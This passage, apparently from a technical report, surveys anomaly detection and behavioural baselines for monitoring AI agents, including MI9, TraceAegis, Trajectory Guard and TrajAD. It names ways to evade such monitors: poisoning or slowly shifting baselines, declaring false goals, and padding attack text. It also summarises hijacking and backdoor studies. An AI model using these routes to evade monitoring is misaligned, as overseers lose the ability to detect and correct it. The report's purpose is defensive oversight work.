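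For an open-ended agent, one unexpected action is weak evidence of a problem, because the predictor is wrong about half the time even when the agent is behaving normally. Totals over a whole session may still be steady. The study included no attacks, and the prediction results omit the tenth agent, a small model trained on Claude 3.7's traces. All the models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

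### Baselines for goals, agents and peer groups

The same agent may behave quite differently depending on its goal, so *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate baseline for each goal. MI9 is a framework for supervising agents while they run. For each goal, it records how often each type of event occurs and each tool is used, along with typical sequences. If the agent's behaviour changes while its goal stays the same, MI9 treats the change as a possible warning.

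MI9 measures changes in tool use with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is calculated from entropy, *H*, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its actions and is zero if it always does the same thing. For two sets of frequencies *p* and *q*, the divergence is *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − *H*(*p*)/2 − *H*(*q*)/2. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for sets with no action in common. For continuous quantities such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than older ones.

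Attackers can exploit per-goal baselines. If a compromised agent can declare that it is "migrating customer data", the software may select a baseline in which thousands of reads are normal. MI9 adopts a new baseline only when the declared goal fits the agent's behaviour and other context, and keeps checking for manipulation in the meantime. A simpler precaution is to take the goal from the system that assigned the task, for example from the type of support ticket, so that the agent cannot choose it.

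A new agent has no history to compare with, a difficulty known as the cold start. MI9 begins with a baseline from similar goals where one exists. Otherwise it uses cautious thresholds and refines them as data accumulates, with general anomaly detection as a fallback. An operator can do much the same with a peer group, a set of agents with the same job, tools and model. Suppose the shop starts a second support agent for another country. It can borrow the first agent's average of 8 records and gradually give more weight to the new agent's own data:

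average to use = (*n* × own average + *k* × peer average)/(*n* + *k*)

*n* is the number of sessions the new agent has completed, and *k* sets how much weight the operator gives to the peers' data. If *k* is 50 and the new agent averages 12 records, the formula gives 8.7 after 10 sessions and 11.2 after 200, when the profile mostly reflects the agent's own behaviour.

Peer groups remain useful even after an agent has its own baseline. If every agent on the same model changes at the same time, a model update is a likely cause. If only one changes, the operator should look for a cause specific to that agent. The comparison fails if an attack reaches the whole group, for example through a help article that all the agents read.

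Wang, Singhal and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios, but that figure covers the complete framework, which also enforces permissions and fixed rules. They give no separate result for the baselines or the cold-start method. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, so the test is weak evidence of how well MI9 would work on real agents.

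### When normal behaviour changes

An agent's normal behaviour can change overnight for harmless reasons. If the shop adds a tool that fetches a whole household's records in one call, the support agent may need three reads instead of eight, and its session length, transitions and data volume will no longer match the baseline. AWS warns that a baseline that isn't updated after deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

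Changing the model can have an equally large effect. In Bhardwaj's trials, the same three scenarios used an average of 106 tokens per run with Llama 4 Maverick and 561 with Mistral Large 3. Average response times ranged from 0.6 to 12.9 seconds across five models. Oderinwale measured a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.52 between coding agents using different generations of the same model family, and 0.53 between two agents that ran the same model in different software. On this evidence, replacing the surrounding software can matter as much as replacing the model.

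A provider can update a model without changing its name, so operators may not know that it has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed the model, but one failure in a small manual check could also be chance.

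A fixed set of test requests can help reveal such changes. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions as the share of requests for which the outcome changes, such as from answering to passing the case to a person. If the outcome changes for 12 of the support agent's 200 test requests after an update, the drift is 6%. The operator also needs to run the old version twice, because its outcomes will not always be the same. If 10 of the 200 outcomes differ between those two runs, then 12 changes after the update are not unusual. This measure covers only the type of outcome, so it would miss an agent that still sends an email but now sends it to someone else.

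One way to handle drift is to keep a separate baseline for each version of the agent. Sanna's experiment is the closest test of this idea, although it compared different models rather than versions of one model. Sanna collected 1,198 traces from six models. Half of the traces were harmless, and half contained a simulated backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Classifiers trained on one model's traces were 92.7% accurate on that model but only 49.2% accurate on the others, no better than guessing. Timing differed most between models, while patterns in the sequence of actions were more stable. A classifier trained on all six models, with the model's name as an extra feature, was 90.6% accurate.

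This supports recording which model produced each trace, but the accuracy figures are probably inflated. Sanna kept only backdoor traces in which at least two features were more than one standard deviation from the harmless average, which guaranteed that every attack was visible in the features. The classifiers also learned from labelled examples of the attacks, whereas a baseline is built only from normal behaviour.

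*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for financial firms. Its software regularly checks the provider's records for a new model version. When it finds one, it suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and any recent data waiting for analysis, and requires a new baseline and fresh approval. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 samples of reasoning. The support agent would produce 500 sessions in under two days, but an agent with ten sessions a day would need seven weeks, and the model might change again in that time. Since a suspended agent does no live work, the samples would have to come from test tasks.

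Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their monitoring only in a simulation with 17 agents, but the test revealed a pitfall in setting alarm thresholds. They first set the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline data. This wrongly flagged about 90% of the high-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed, because the comparison used different sample sizes from those in live monitoring, and smaller samples vary more by chance. The problem disappeared when they set the threshold using samples that matched live conditions.

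### When bad behaviour enters the baseline

A baseline can also be wrong because the learning period includes an attack. Suppose an attacker made the support agent read 40 records in 25 of its 500 sessions. The average would rise from 8 to 9.6, and the standard deviation from 3 to about 7.6. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would move from 17 records to 32, so the attacker could read 30 records per session without triggering it. The median, the middle value when sessions are sorted by the number of records read, would stay close to 8. Summaries based on medians and percentiles therefore tolerate a small amount of contamination much better, though they would not help if most of the sessions were contaminated.

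An attacker can also shift a rolling baseline slowly. Suppose the software learns from the previous week, and a hijacked support agent reads one more record per session each week. A typical session is then a third of a standard deviation above the baseline, well within ordinary variation. After 26 weeks the agent reads 34 records per session, and the baseline has risen with it.

A frozen reference, a copy of the original profile that does not update, would expose this. After nine weeks, the average session would reach 17 records, three standard deviations above the reference. Comparing weekly averages would reveal the rise much sooner. The average of 2,016 sessions varies by only about 0.07 records by chance, so a rise of one record in a week is very unlikely to be random. But legitimate drift can cause the same rise, so someone still has to find out why it happened. A practical compromise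 is to score individual sessions against the rolling baseline and have a person check every week or month how far that baseline has moved from the frozen reference.

Delayed updates are another safeguard. The software waits, perhaps for two weeks, before adding a session to the baseline, and leaves out any session that reviewers have since marked as bad. If the operator discovers an attack after ten days, none of it has entered the baseline. A delay does little against an attack that nobody notices. The AEBA draft's paired 24-hour and 90-day baselines offer some protection against gradual change, but both windows move, so a patient enough attacker could shift both baselines.

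The case for frozen references and delayed updates rests mainly on this kind of reasoning. Sanna's design assumes that clean traces are available for training. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studies slow drift, but in simulated walking robots whose sensor readings gradually become wrong, and each run begins with 300 clean steps. It therefore tests whether a detector notices gradual change after learning from good data, but doesn't test what happens when the training data is already bad.

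The remedies for drift and contamination can also conflict. Discarding the baseline after every update prevents the false alarms that an outdated one would cause, but it starts a new learning period each time, and an attacker's activity during that period may be learned as normal. The support agent's operator could reduce this risk by building the first profile of each new version from supervised test tasks and checking large differences from the previous version before accepting them.

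## Scoring unusual counts, rates and first-time actions

The simplest detectors compare a session with the baseline using only metadata. They are cheap to run, and nobody has to read customers' messages.

### The z-score and its robust version

The z-score measures how far one value is from its average:

*z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*

Here *x* is the value in the new session, and *m* and *s* are the baseline's mean and standard deviation. The support agent's mean is 8 records and its standard deviation is 3, so a session that reads 26 has a z-score of (26 − 8)/3 = 6, well above a typical alarm threshold of 3. If the agent reads the usual 8 records but sends its reply to a wrong address, the z-score is 0, so no threshold on the record count could catch the mistake.

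The same threshold can miss every unusually low count. The lowest possible count, 0 records, has a z-score of −2.7, so an alarm set at 3 would not go off even if the agent stopped looking up customers altogether. Rates are also erratic in short sessions. Two calls in five seconds amount to 24 calls a minute, six times the rate in the earlier example, even if nothing is wrong.

The number of false alarms depends on the shape of the data. If the values follow a bell curve, about 1 harmless session in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Without that assumption, the share could be as high as 1 in 10. Since counts are often skewed, an operator should check how many past sessions would have triggered the alarm.

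Because a few extreme sessions can distort the mean and standard deviation, the robust z-score replaces both:

robust *z* = (*x* − median)/(1.48 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of past sessions from their median. The factor 1.48 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. If the support agent's median is 8 and its MAD is 2, a session that reads 26 records scores 6.1. With the contaminated baseline from the earlier example, the ordinary z-score for that session falls from 6 to 2.2, below the threshold, while the robust score barely changes.

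The robust version fails when most sessions have the same value. If the support agent sends exactly one email in nearly every session, the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

### Quantile thresholds for skewed counts

A quantile threshold doesn't assume that counts follow any particular distribution. The operator chooses an acceptable false positive rate and sets the threshold so that only that share of past sessions exceeded it. Suppose five of the support agent's 500 sessions read more than 18 records. For a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags any session that reads more than 18. The detector gives only a yes or no, so it raises the same alarm for 19 records as for 4,000.

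Low false positive rates require a lot of data. An operator who wants to flag only 1 harmless session in 500 needs at least 500 past sessions to find the right threshold. *agentnorm*, an open-source library for monitoring agents, warns users who have fewer and uses the highest value seen so far as the threshold. With 75 past sessions, the next one has a 1 in 76 chance of exceeding that value even if nothing has changed, so the false positive rate is about 1.3% instead of the intended 0.2%.

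If harmless values already vary widely, the threshold has to be so high that it misses large increases. In its developer's tests, the *agentnorm* library monitored simulated agents whose tools returned results of very different sizes. Each of 2,400 test runs contained one oversized result. With alarms set for a total false positive rate of 1%, the library flagged 69% of the runs when the result was 100 times its normal size, 26% at 30 times and only 5% at 10 times. Even with a false positive rate of 20%, it caught only 31% of the tenfold increases.

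### Comparing a recent period with the baseline

A change too small to notice in one session may be obvious over a whole day. The Mann-Whitney test, which Wang and colleagues use in MI9, compares every recent value with every baseline value. Its statistic *U* is the number of pairs in which the recent value is higher, with ties counting as half. For *a* recent sessions and *b* baseline sessions, *U* has a mean of *ab*/2 and a standard deviation of √[*ab*(*a* + *b* + 1)/12] if nothing has changed.

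Suppose the support agent starts reading one more record per session. A typical session then has a z-score of only 0.33, but one day of data is enough to show the change. Comparing each of the day's 288 sessions with each of the 500 in the baseline gives 144,000 pairs. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, the recent value is higher in about 59% of the pairs, which is 4.4 standard deviations above the 50% expected if nothing had changed.

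The test is poor at catching a single bad session. It uses only the order of the values, so a session with 4,000 reads can have the higher value in at most 500 of the 144,000 pairs, the same as a session with 30. Repeating a test also increases the risk of a false alarm. In *agentnorm*'s simulations of an unchanging agent, a standard test checked whether the agent's share of flagged runs had risen. A single test after 10,000 runs gave a false alarm in 4% of simulations, while testing after every run gave at least one in 35%.

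The detector can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, defined earlier, to compare the recent mix of tools with the baseline mix. Some software uses natural logarithms, which lowers the maximum from 1 to about 0.69 (*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, 2026). A threshold therefore can't be copied from one program to another without checking the scale.

This measure is weak for single sessions. A typical support session has 8 reads, 2 searches, 1 update and 1 email. If the reads rise to 26 and nothing else changes, they go from 67% to 87% of all calls, but the divergence is only 0.04. Twelve calls drawn at random in the usual proportions would diverge more from the baseline, by 0.06 on average. Real sessions are more regular than random draws, but the operator would still need to pool many sessions.

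Harmless runs of real agents can differ even more. *AgentMark* (2026) compared the probabilities an agent assigned to its possible next actions when it repeated a task. The average divergence was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step, but over whole runs it was 0.18 in one set of tasks and 0.46 in another, because the runs took different routes.

The threshold should therefore come from the agent's own normal variation. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), which simulates financial markets, splits an agent's 50 sampled actions into random halves 100 times, measures the divergence between the halves each time, and uses the 95th percentile as the threshold. But it applies this threshold to comparisons between full sets of 50. Halves of 25 differ more by chance than full sets do, so the threshold is probably too high and will miss some real differences. Narayanan and Nagaraj's mismatch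 in sample sizes had the opposite effect and produced false alarms.

Comparing an agent's mix of actions with the expected mix can give earlier warning of a violation than counting prohibited actions. In a simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), the comparison gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, while counting prohibited actions gave 12. Harmless actions always changed first in the simulation by design, so the result shows only that the method works when there is an early sign to detect.

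### First-time tools and destinations

A novelty rule lists every tool and destination in the baseline and flags anything that isn't on the list. Unlike an average, it can catch a single unusual call, such as the support agent's first use of an export tool. The rule can check a tool's name using only metadata, but to check a destination it must read one field from the call's arguments.

A normal action can be rare enough to be missing from the baseline. Suppose the shop also lets the support agent issue refunds, but none of the 500 baseline sessions included one. If a share *f* of harmless sessions involves a refund, the chance of seeing none in 500 is (1 − *f*)⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/500, or 0.6% (the rule of three). Refunds could therefore occur in up to 0.6% of harmless sessions. At 288 sessions a day, that is up to 1.7 harmless alarms a day until the operator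 adds the refund tool to the list.

A similar calculation shows whether a novelty rule is worth using for destinations. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next recipient is new is roughly the number of recipients seen exactly once divided by the number of emails. If 400 of the support agent's last 500 emails went to people it wrote to only once, about 80% of future emails will go to someone new, and the rule would flag about 230 a day. For the agent that sends the same manager a sales report every evening, the estimate is close to zero, so a new address is strong evidence of a problem.

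The table shows how three of these rules score the support agent.

| Session | z-score for reads | More than 18 reads? | New tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint with 14 reads | 2 | No | No |
| 26 reads | 6 | Yes | No |
| 8 reads, reply sent to a wrong address | 0 | No | No |
| 8 reads, first refund | 0 | No | Yes |

The reply to the wrong address triggers none of them. A rule that flags new recipients might catch it, but would also flag most harmless sessions.

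Novelty rules are least useful for a new agent. *agentnorm*'s developer applied detectors built from other agents' history to a new live agent, and the detectors flagged every harmless run because every tool counted as new. The call-count detector alone flagged 54% of the runs. The developer then made the tool rule less strict for new agents and switched off the call-count detector until there was enough history. This removed the false alarms, but in a later simulation with a new agent version, the library missed all 1,000 runs with planted bursts of repeated or extra calls.

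### Combining several scores

The simplest way to combine detectors is to flag a session when any of them raises an alarm. *agentnorm* keeps its scores separate so that the alarm can show what was unusual. But five detectors that each flag 1% of harmless sessions could together flag up to 5%, so *agentnorm* divides one overall false-alarm limit among its detectors.

A combined score can catch a session that is slightly unusual in several ways. One option is to add the squares of the z-scores, but this treats the features as independent evidence. Suppose a session has z-scores of 3 for both reads and duration, giving a sum of 18. If the two features were independent and followed bell curves, a harmless session would reach 18 about once in 8,100 sessions, or once a month for the support agent. In practice, the two usually rise together, so the second score adds little information.

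The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It is the single-session counterpart of the *T*² statistic in AgentAssay. For two features with correlation *ρ*, its square is:

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²)/(1 − *ρ*²)

If the correlation between reads and duration is 0.9, *D*² is 9.5 instead of 18. About one in 114 harmless sessions reaches that value, or two to three a day. The formula can also detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. If reads are 1.5 standard deviations above average but duration is 1.5 below, *D*² is 45, because the agent read many records in unusually little time. The distance becomes unreliable when there are many features and few past sessions, since the operator has to estimate every correlation from those sessions.

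Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, combined this distance with thresholds that follow a moving average. In simulations of agents drifting from their goals, this reduced the false positive rate from 4.5% with fixed thresholds to 0.9%, and the detection time from 12.3 seconds to 5.6. One flaw in the published formula is that the moving average includes the value being checked, which makes every deviation look a quarter smaller at the default setting.

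An Isolation Forest avoids the assumption that normal sessions form a single cluster. As *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) explains, it builds many random decision trees that keep splitting the data, on the principle that unusual points take fewer splits to isolate. A split might separate sessions with more than 15 reads from the rest. The usual score is:

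score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

*h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the session, and *c* is the average expected given the number of sessions used to build each tree. For 256 sessions, *c* is about 10.2. A session isolated after an average of three splits scores 0.82, while one that takes an average of 10.2 scores 0.5.

The forest can detect a session that falls between two normal groups, such as short routine questions and long complaints, even if each of its values is close to the overall average. But it doesn't directly show which feature made a session unusual. It also doesn't correct for features that measure nearly the same thing. If four of five features measure how much the agent read, about four fifths of the random splits will use them, and a new destination will have little effect on the score. The operator should remove near-duplicate features first.

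### Tests on recorded agent runs

The most encouraging result for an Isolation Forest comes from Pathak, Kumar and colleagues' *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025). They ran two multi-agent systems, one for analysing stocks and the other for research and writing, and trained the forest only on normal traces. The forest caught 97% of the failures in the first system and 92% in the second. The published precision and recall imply false positive rates of about 23% and 16%, respectively.

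These failures were not attacks, and many were easy to find because of how they were labelled. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, and the features included the numbers of tools and steps. By that definition, every normal session of the support agent would be anomalous, because it reads several records. The failures that two of their other detectors missed were mostly short traces that took a wrong path without loops or errors.

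*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an anomaly as a wrong action and reports much weaker results. It tests 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by agents solving escape-room puzzles. Among detectors that used no labels, only language-model judges gave a useful signal, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60. The best detector trained only on normal actions reached 0.70, and the best one trained on labelled errors reached 0.88. Many of these detectors also used the text of the actions, so simple counts would probably do no better.

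To detect attacks, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested ten session features that did not include tool names, such as length and the variety of tools. On recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.741 when trained on labelled attacks from AgentDojo, but 0.482, about the same as guessing, when trained on a different, synthetic benchmark. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a similarly modest AUROC of 0.64 for metadata alone.

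Simple features work best on blatant attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026), the synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used, includes a basic classifier with six features, among them the number of steps and a count of suspicious keywords. The classifier flagged 88% of sessions in which the attacker took over completely, but only 8% of partial hijacks and 23% of sessions in which the agent acted on the attack later.

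Attackers can also influence some of the measurements. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the malicious text in each AgentDrift attack, which made the tools' results longer and more like those in normal sessions. Recall for a classifier using session features and tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

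No published study appears to have tested these detectors on a company's live agent logs containing known attacks. Shukla collected 8,400 events from a working office assistant, but compared detection times and false positive rates in simulations. The developer's test of *agentnorm* used only tens of real runs, all from one deployment, and artificially generated attacks.

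## Checking the order and content of actions

Simple counts don't capture the order of an agent's calls or most of what the calls contain. The support agent could email a customer before looking up the answer, or send one customer's record to another customer, without changing any total. Checking the order of calls may catch the first problem, and checking their arguments and results may catch the second.

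### Transition probabilities

The simplest model of order is a Markov chain, which predicts each call from the one before it. The operator counts how often one tool directly follows another in the baseline and divides that count by the number of calls to the first tool. Suppose the support agent's 500 sessions contain 4,000 reads, 1,000 searches, 500 updates and 500 emails.

| Transition | Times in the baseline | Probability |
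|---|---|---|
| Search, then update | 500 of 1,000 searches | 0.5 |
| Update, then email | 480 of 500 updates | 0.96 |
| Read, then email | 20 of 4,000 reads | 0.005 |
| Email, then read | 10 of 500 emails | 0.02 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a longer sequence once its first call is known. A session that ends with a search, an update and an email is common, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. If a hijacked agent reads a record, emails it to someone and reads the next, that sequence has a probability of 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. All three calls use familiar tools, so a rule that flags new tools would miss them.

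Each additional call lowers the product, so a long session looks improbable even if it is normal. To correct for this, a detector can average the surprise of each transition, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the transition's probability. The common path above averages 0.5 bits per transition and the suspicious one 6.6. But an average can hide a single strange step. If ten transitions have a surprise of 1 bit each and an eleventh has 7.6, the average is only 1.6, so it makes sense to check the highest value as well.

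A transition that never occurs in the baseline has an estimated probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. If the support agent has never sent two emails in a row, the estimate becomes 1/505, because the baseline has 500 emails and five possible next steps (any of four tools or the end of the session). Estimates for rarely used tools remain poor. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which maps agents' tool calls as a Markov chain, leaves out any action with fewer than 20 occurrences. Even after 20 calls, a transition that has never occurred could have a true probability of up to about 14%.

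An agent with 50 tools has 2,500 possible transitions from one tool call to the next, too many to estimate from a few hundred sessions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) replaces the tools with five risk levels, which leaves only 25 probabilities to estimate. It estimates them from 2,375 transitions in 285 traces. An agent at the safe level had a 54% chance of staying there at the next step and a 32% chance of moving to mild risk. From mild risk, it had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation, so a safe agent had about a 4% chance of reaching a violation in two steps by this route. Such estimates could support a warning before harm occurs, but they require labelled traces that include violations, not just a record of normal behaviour.

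A Markov chain also has a short memory, so it can't show whether the support agent looked up the right customer five calls before it sent the email. Modelling longer sequences would capture this but would need much more data. With four tools there are 4,096 possible sequences of six calls, and with 20 tools there are 64 million, so many harmless sequences would never appear in the baseline.

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes using a hidden Markov model to estimate how far an attack has progressed. The monitor cannot observe this directly, so the model infers it from the agent's calls. The design has six stages, from exploring the available tools to sending data out, and describes each call with 20 features. In one example, an attacker makes a banking agent check a balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money. The agent is allowed to do all of these things,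 but ChainWatch would issue a warning at the third call and block the fourth.

But a customer paying a new builder for the first time could produce the same four calls. ChainWatch is only a design so far, and Narayan and colleagues have not measured its recall or false positive rate. They traced five known attacks through it on paper, and still have to estimate the transition probabilities from data. They found no existing benchmark with labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack.

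### Structure first, then meaning

*TraceAegis* checks the order of the calls and then their content. One of its two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It gets a list of valid symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each of those departments.

To build the profile, the software assigns each tool a level, starting with the tool's earliest position in any normal trace. It then lowers that number where traces conflict, and rechecks every other trace containing the tool until nothing changes. One trace might list orthopaedics before psychiatry, while another lists them in reverse order. Each department comes third in one of the traces, so both get level 3, and their order no longer matters.

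The software then splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. The sequence of keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one ending in each department. This makes the baseline much smaller, because the 5,220 possible sequences of visits to one, two or three different departments out of 18 require only 18 units.

A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit is appropriate. For example, if one normal trace sends a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics and another sends a patient with arm pain there, the combined rule lists both symptoms. The model keeps conditions that appear in most examples and drops outliers, which may remove some rare but legitimate cases.

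The structural check flags a new trace if any of its units has never occurred before. If the trace passes, a language model runs a semantic check, comparing the trace's content with the stored conditions. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the structural check, because other patients go there, but should fail the semantic one. One similar item in each set of conditions is enough for a match, which probably reduces false alarms but misses some mismatches.

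The developers tested the method on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contained new, malicious sequences, and half contained familiar sequences with the wrong content. The table compares the full method's F1 score with that of the same language model used alone.

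| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, full method | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The full method had the higher F1 in every case, but the choice of model affected its results, mainly on content anomalies. In the purchasing test, the method detected all 150 new sequences with every model. It detected only 64 of the 150 content anomalies with Gemma, compared with 130 with either GPT-OSS or DeepSeek.

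The published accuracy figures are consistent with a balanced test set of 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. Assuming that split, the false positive rate was about 3% for the best result, DeepSeek in the clinic, and ranged from about 1% to 36% across all models and scenarios. A live agent would have a much smaller share of abnormal sessions than this test set, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

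An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes, showed that the levels mattered most. In the clinic test with DeepSeek, F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.91 without the conditions and to 0.76 without the levels. With GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.95 to 0.89 without the conditions and to 0.50 without the levels. The last score is worse than the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every trace in a balanced test. Without the split into units, the language model tended to merge visits to several departments into one confused rule.

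The levels work well here because both test agents follow a largely fixed workflow. The support agent's workflow varies more because it often reads more records after searching the help articles. The published procedure would put reading and searching on the same level, so it would not check their order. It would still require both to come before the ticket update, but the structural check would be weaker than in the clinic. The procedure would also flag any harmless action missing from the baseline, such as a first refund.

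*TraceAegis* also reports an exercise at a technology company. A red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, targeted an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent normally collects background information, prepares it, analyses the code, runs checks and then writes a report. In one attack, a file the agent had fetched made it write the report before running the checks.

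The software caught 132 of 140 crafted anomalies of this kind, or 94.3%. The paper calls this accuracy, but it is recall, because all 140 cases were anomalous. There is no false positive rate for the exercise, so it doesn't show how many harmless sessions the company would have had to review. The attacks took place in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and the test was not independent, because the paper's authors carried out the attacks. The exercise still adds to the benchmark, because the agent had a real job.

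### Learning what a whole session should look like

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first converts the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then uses a recurrent neural network, which reads the sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. The network compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and uses them to reconstruct the original steps. Because it was trained only on normal sequences, it should reconstruct an incoherent one poorly.

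A coherent plan can still be wrong for the task, so the network also learns to match plans to tasks. Training minimises the following quantity:

loss = max(0, *d*(task, own plan) − *d*(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

Here *d* is the distance between the summary of a task and the summary of a plan. The first term is zero when a task is at least 1 closer to its own plan than to another task's plan. Using both terms gave an F1 of 0.92 on validation data, compared with 0.82 for task matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

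Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal plans from two datasets. To create anomalies for testing, he had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other normal plans. For example, it added a search for new apps to the plan for a mobile phone customer who had asked to add international calling and upgrade a phone. F1 was 0.88 on the dataset with plain-language steps and 0.94 on the one with structured tool calls. The precision and recall imply false positive rates of roughly 10% and 4%.

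Advani also tested an Isolation Forest on the average embedding of all steps. Its F1 was only 0.53, while flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63. Averaging is a poor way to find one bad step because the normal steps around it dominate the average.

The main advantage of Trajectory Guard is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, while language models asked to judge the same plans took between 557 and 892. A gateway could therefore run it before a call without much delay. However, one of the language models, Gemini Flash 1.5, was more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95 on the combined synthetic data compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

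Advani acknowledges that using anomalies written by GPT-5 risks circularity, since a detector scores well by finding the kind of mistake that one model generates. The inserted steps also lengthen each plan, and long plans are harder to reconstruct, so the detector may partly be responding to length. F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten. The support agent averages 12 calls per session, which would put it in the harder group.

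In a later test on records from outside sources, the detector flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set included normal sessions, so the results don't show whether the detector also flags most harmless sessions from an unfamiliar source.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the step at which a session went wrong. They focus on procedural errors rather than attacks. An agent may reason badly, make a wrong tool call, waste steps in a loop, or carry on when the task is impossible or already complete. Looping and failing to stop are typical of runaway agents.

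Researchers built a dataset by changing one step in a correct trace and having a language model continue from the mistake. This gave them the location of the first error without manual labelling. Pairing each faulty trace with its original produced 63,484 traces from 13 kinds of task. People who reviewed 500 of these traces agreed with the labelled location in 94.5% of cases.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on these examples. This raised its average F1 for normal and faulty traces from 70.4% to 81.8% and its score for locating the error from 5.5% to 53.75%. A location counted as correct only if the model gave the right step number and described the fault in terms similar to the reference answer. The researchers required the description because models could reach about 71.5% by step number alone, often without having found the fault.

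The training and test sets contained different traces but the same 13 kinds of task. In a harder test, Liu and colleagues withheld from training all tasks involving actions in simulated physical environments. The model detected errors almost as well as one trained on those tasks too, with an F1 of 83.1% compared with 83.8%. Its score for locating the error was much lower, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%. Locating an error therefore depended more on familiarity with the task than detecting one did.

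A step number helps whoever reviews an alarm, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent's software could also use it to return automatically to the state before the error and try again, instead of repeating the whole task. But this works only for actions that the software can undo. If the support agent has already sent a record to the wrong person, returning to the previous step doesn't retrieve it. The step number is also right only about half the time, so an automatic system would often return to the wrong step.

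### How much the content helps

Zavrak measured the value of content most directly, by giving the same kind of classifier either metadata or content. Each session was a graph of tool calls, with lines connecting consecutive calls and calls that appeared to share data, such as a file name returned by one tool and used in another's arguments. For each call, the metadata version contained the tool's name, a code computed from the arguments and the length of the result. The content version contained embeddings of the arguments and results.

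The main data came from RAS-Eval, with 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions. GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs, had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. Most attacks changed what the agent sent to a tool or received from it but left the pattern of calls much the same, which explains why content mattered so much.

The order of the calls mattered far less. A neural network without the graph reached 0.896, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, matched GraphSAGE at 0.917. Both used pooled embeddings, which combine all the calls and discard their order. The best results came from methods that combine many decision trees, also without the graph. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.975 and a recall of 93%, and flagged 7% of harmless sessions. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.974 and a recall of 97%, but flagged 19% of harmless sessions.

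This seems to conflict with the ablation of TraceAegis, where structure mattered more than content. The results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of anomalies. Half of those in the clinic and purchasing tests involved new sequences, while Zavrak's attacks mainly changed arguments and results. An operator can't know in advance which kind of attack to expect, so there is good reason to check both structure and content.

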